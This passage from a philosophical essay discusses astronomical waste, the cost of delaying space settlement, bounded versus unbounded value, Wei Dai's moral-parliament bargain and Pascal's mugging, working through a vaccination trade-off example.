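A limit on value doesn't always make the loss negligible. If it took two trillion galaxies to achieve half the greatest possible value, then with the 20 billion or so now within reach, value would still grow almost in proportion to resources, and the yearly loss would be 99 per cent of λ. Someone who believes that value is bounded therefore also has to say roughly how many resources it would take to get near the bound.

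The best argument for setting α to 1 is that a happy life seems equally good whether or not people are living in some other galaxy. With α below 1, an extra life would add less to the total because of strangers whom the person will never meet or hear of. The argument is much less convincing for achievements such as knowledge. If a thousand isolated civilisations prove the same theorem, the last proof seems to add less than the first.

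The growth term in the Ramsey formula, ηg, has the same structure as αλ. Economists forecast g from evidence but must choose η by judgement. Cosmologists can measure λ far more accurately than anyone can forecast growth, but choosing α is as much a matter of judgement as choosing η.

### Small fractions of a vast total

A loss of one part in five billion is still enormous in absolute terms. *Nick Bostrom: How big is the cosmic endowment?* quotes an image in which a single teardrop of joy stands for all the happiness in one life. The tears for all the lives the future could hold would fill the Earth's oceans every second for 10²³ years. A year's delay at λ would lose enough tears to fill the oceans every second for 18 trillion years. LessWrong's entry on astronomical waste similarly says that the energy lost each year could have powered a civilisation like ours for many billions of years.

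Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that an act's importance depends on the absolute size of the difference it makes, however large the universe around it. If a hundred thousand other planets had each suffered their own holocaust, the one on Earth would be a tiny fraction of all suffering, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives.

Ord can judge delay by the fraction of resources lost because he compares delay with changes that also scale with the whole future. The future's size therefore cancels, as it does in Bostrom's exchange.

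The total number of lives the future could hold doesn't cancel when the alternative is a benefit of fixed size. Suppose a government could bring settlement forward by a day, but only by cancelling a vaccination programme that would save 10,000 people. If the future could hold 10³⁰ lives, a day's delay would lose about 5 × 10¹⁷ of them, and on the impersonal view the government should cancel the programme. If the future could hold only 10¹⁵, the delay would lose about 500 lives, and the government should keep it. λ is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the total, and the break-even point is about 2 × 10¹⁶ lives.

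*The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same conflict on a larger scale. A superintelligence starts with limited resources. It needs them to reach the energy that is going to waste elsewhere, but it also needs some of them to keep people on Earth alive. The post assumes that creating value always requires energy, so any delay in collecting the energy loses potential value. The superintelligence couldn't decide how much to leave for the people on Earth just from knowing that a year's wait loses one part in five billion.

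A loss can't be usefully measured as a fraction of the total if the total is infinite. Bostrom thinks recent evidence suggests that the universe probably contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. No finite gain or loss can change an infinite total, so an ethical theory that adds up all the value in the world would treat every act as equally good. λ avoids this problem because it counts only the affectable universe, which is finite, but leaving out everything else is another choice about what counts. Bostrom examines various ways of changing the sum and finds that they are only partly effective and tend to have serious side effects.

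### Is the waste too small to care about?

Even the whole affectable universe may be small compared with what people once thought possible. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, notes that people used to think the universe might support unlimited computation. The best guess is now a finite amount, perhaps 10¹²⁰ operations.

Dai imagines two people making a bargain before they know how much computation the universe can support. Tom is a utilitarian who wants as much total welfare as possible and hardly discounts the future. Eve is selfish and impatient. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s. If the universe is small, Tom will give Eve $1 million. If it is large, Eve will give Tom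 $100,000. Eve expects to gain $450,000 on average. Tom also thinks the bargain is good for him, because money that could improve such a vast future is worth far more to him than money in a small universe.

Dai then applies this to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes that such a person imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. The delegates who care most about astronomical waste would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Since the universe now looks small, the delegates who care little about waste would be in control. Dai still cares about astronomical waste and asks whether he should stop.

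One reply to Dai is that delegates should make bargains that respond to later discoveries. But as another commenter pointed out, this bargain already depends on a discovery, and both sides want it even though it leaves Tom's delegates with less power in a small universe. A better reply is to hold delegates only to bargains they would have made with today's evidence. If the delegates had known the universe was small, Tom's side would have gained nothing by giving up its votes here. This reply is weaker while cosmology remains uncertain, because both sides could still benefit from a bargain about future discoveries.

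Dai acknowledges that his conclusion may count against the parliamentary model, but he thinks other approaches have the same difficulty. Without trades, a person could choose an option that is worse than an alternative according to some of the theories they take seriously, and better according to none. *Moral trade, impact distributions and large worlds* considers related bargains, in which theories agree behind a veil of ignorance on how much influence each will have over people who differ in their impact on the world.

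This affects how much influence total utilitarianism should have over someone who isn't sure it is true. It doesn't change λ, or how much delay a total utilitarian should accept for a given reduction in risk. In the vaccination example, a person who gives total utilitarianism only a few seats in their parliament might keep the programme even if the future could hold 10³⁰ lives. If they instead multiplied each theory's probability by the number of lives it counts, total utilitarianism would decide the outcome even at the same low probability.

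In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) looks for value outside this universe. If our universe is a simulation running inside a much larger one, our descendants might find a way out or influence what happens there. Dai thinks they could easily make a philosophical mistake and lose more than our whole universe is worth. If that is a serious possibility, the case for a long reflection is stronger, and λ measures only part of what is at stake.

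### Distrust of very large numbers

Dai considers whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a huge reward. Even if the stranger is very unlikely to keep the promise, a large enough reward seems to make paying worthwhile. Dai isn't sure, but notes that he is recommending only that people put themselves in a position to work out the answer.

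The case for λ itself depends less on small probabilities. If humanity is going to settle space and the standard model is right, a year's delay in setting out will almost certainly put some galaxies out of reach. Estimates of how many people would live in those galaxies, and of whether anyone will ever reach them, are doubtful. Someone who distrusts them can cut them by a factor of a trillion without changing the trade-off between delay and extinction risk, because the cut reduces the losses from both by the same factor. The same cut would reverse the decision about the vaccination programme, because it would lower the loss from 5 × 10¹⁷ lives to about 500,000, or to fewer than 10,000 if the factor were 100 trillion.

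If value had a limit, no one would need to guess how far to cut. Commenters on Dai's earlier post disagreed about whether such a limit is justified. One called it as artificial as putting a limit on the real numbers. Another replied that it solves many problems, including Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble with a small chance of a huge prize appears to be worth any price. Solving those problems is a good reason to want a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit should be. One possibility is that the whole future could never be worth more than 10¹⁵ happy lives, and that each extra galaxy would add no more value than the one before. In that case, a day's delay would lose the equivalent of at most about 500 lives, and the government should go ahead with the vaccinations.
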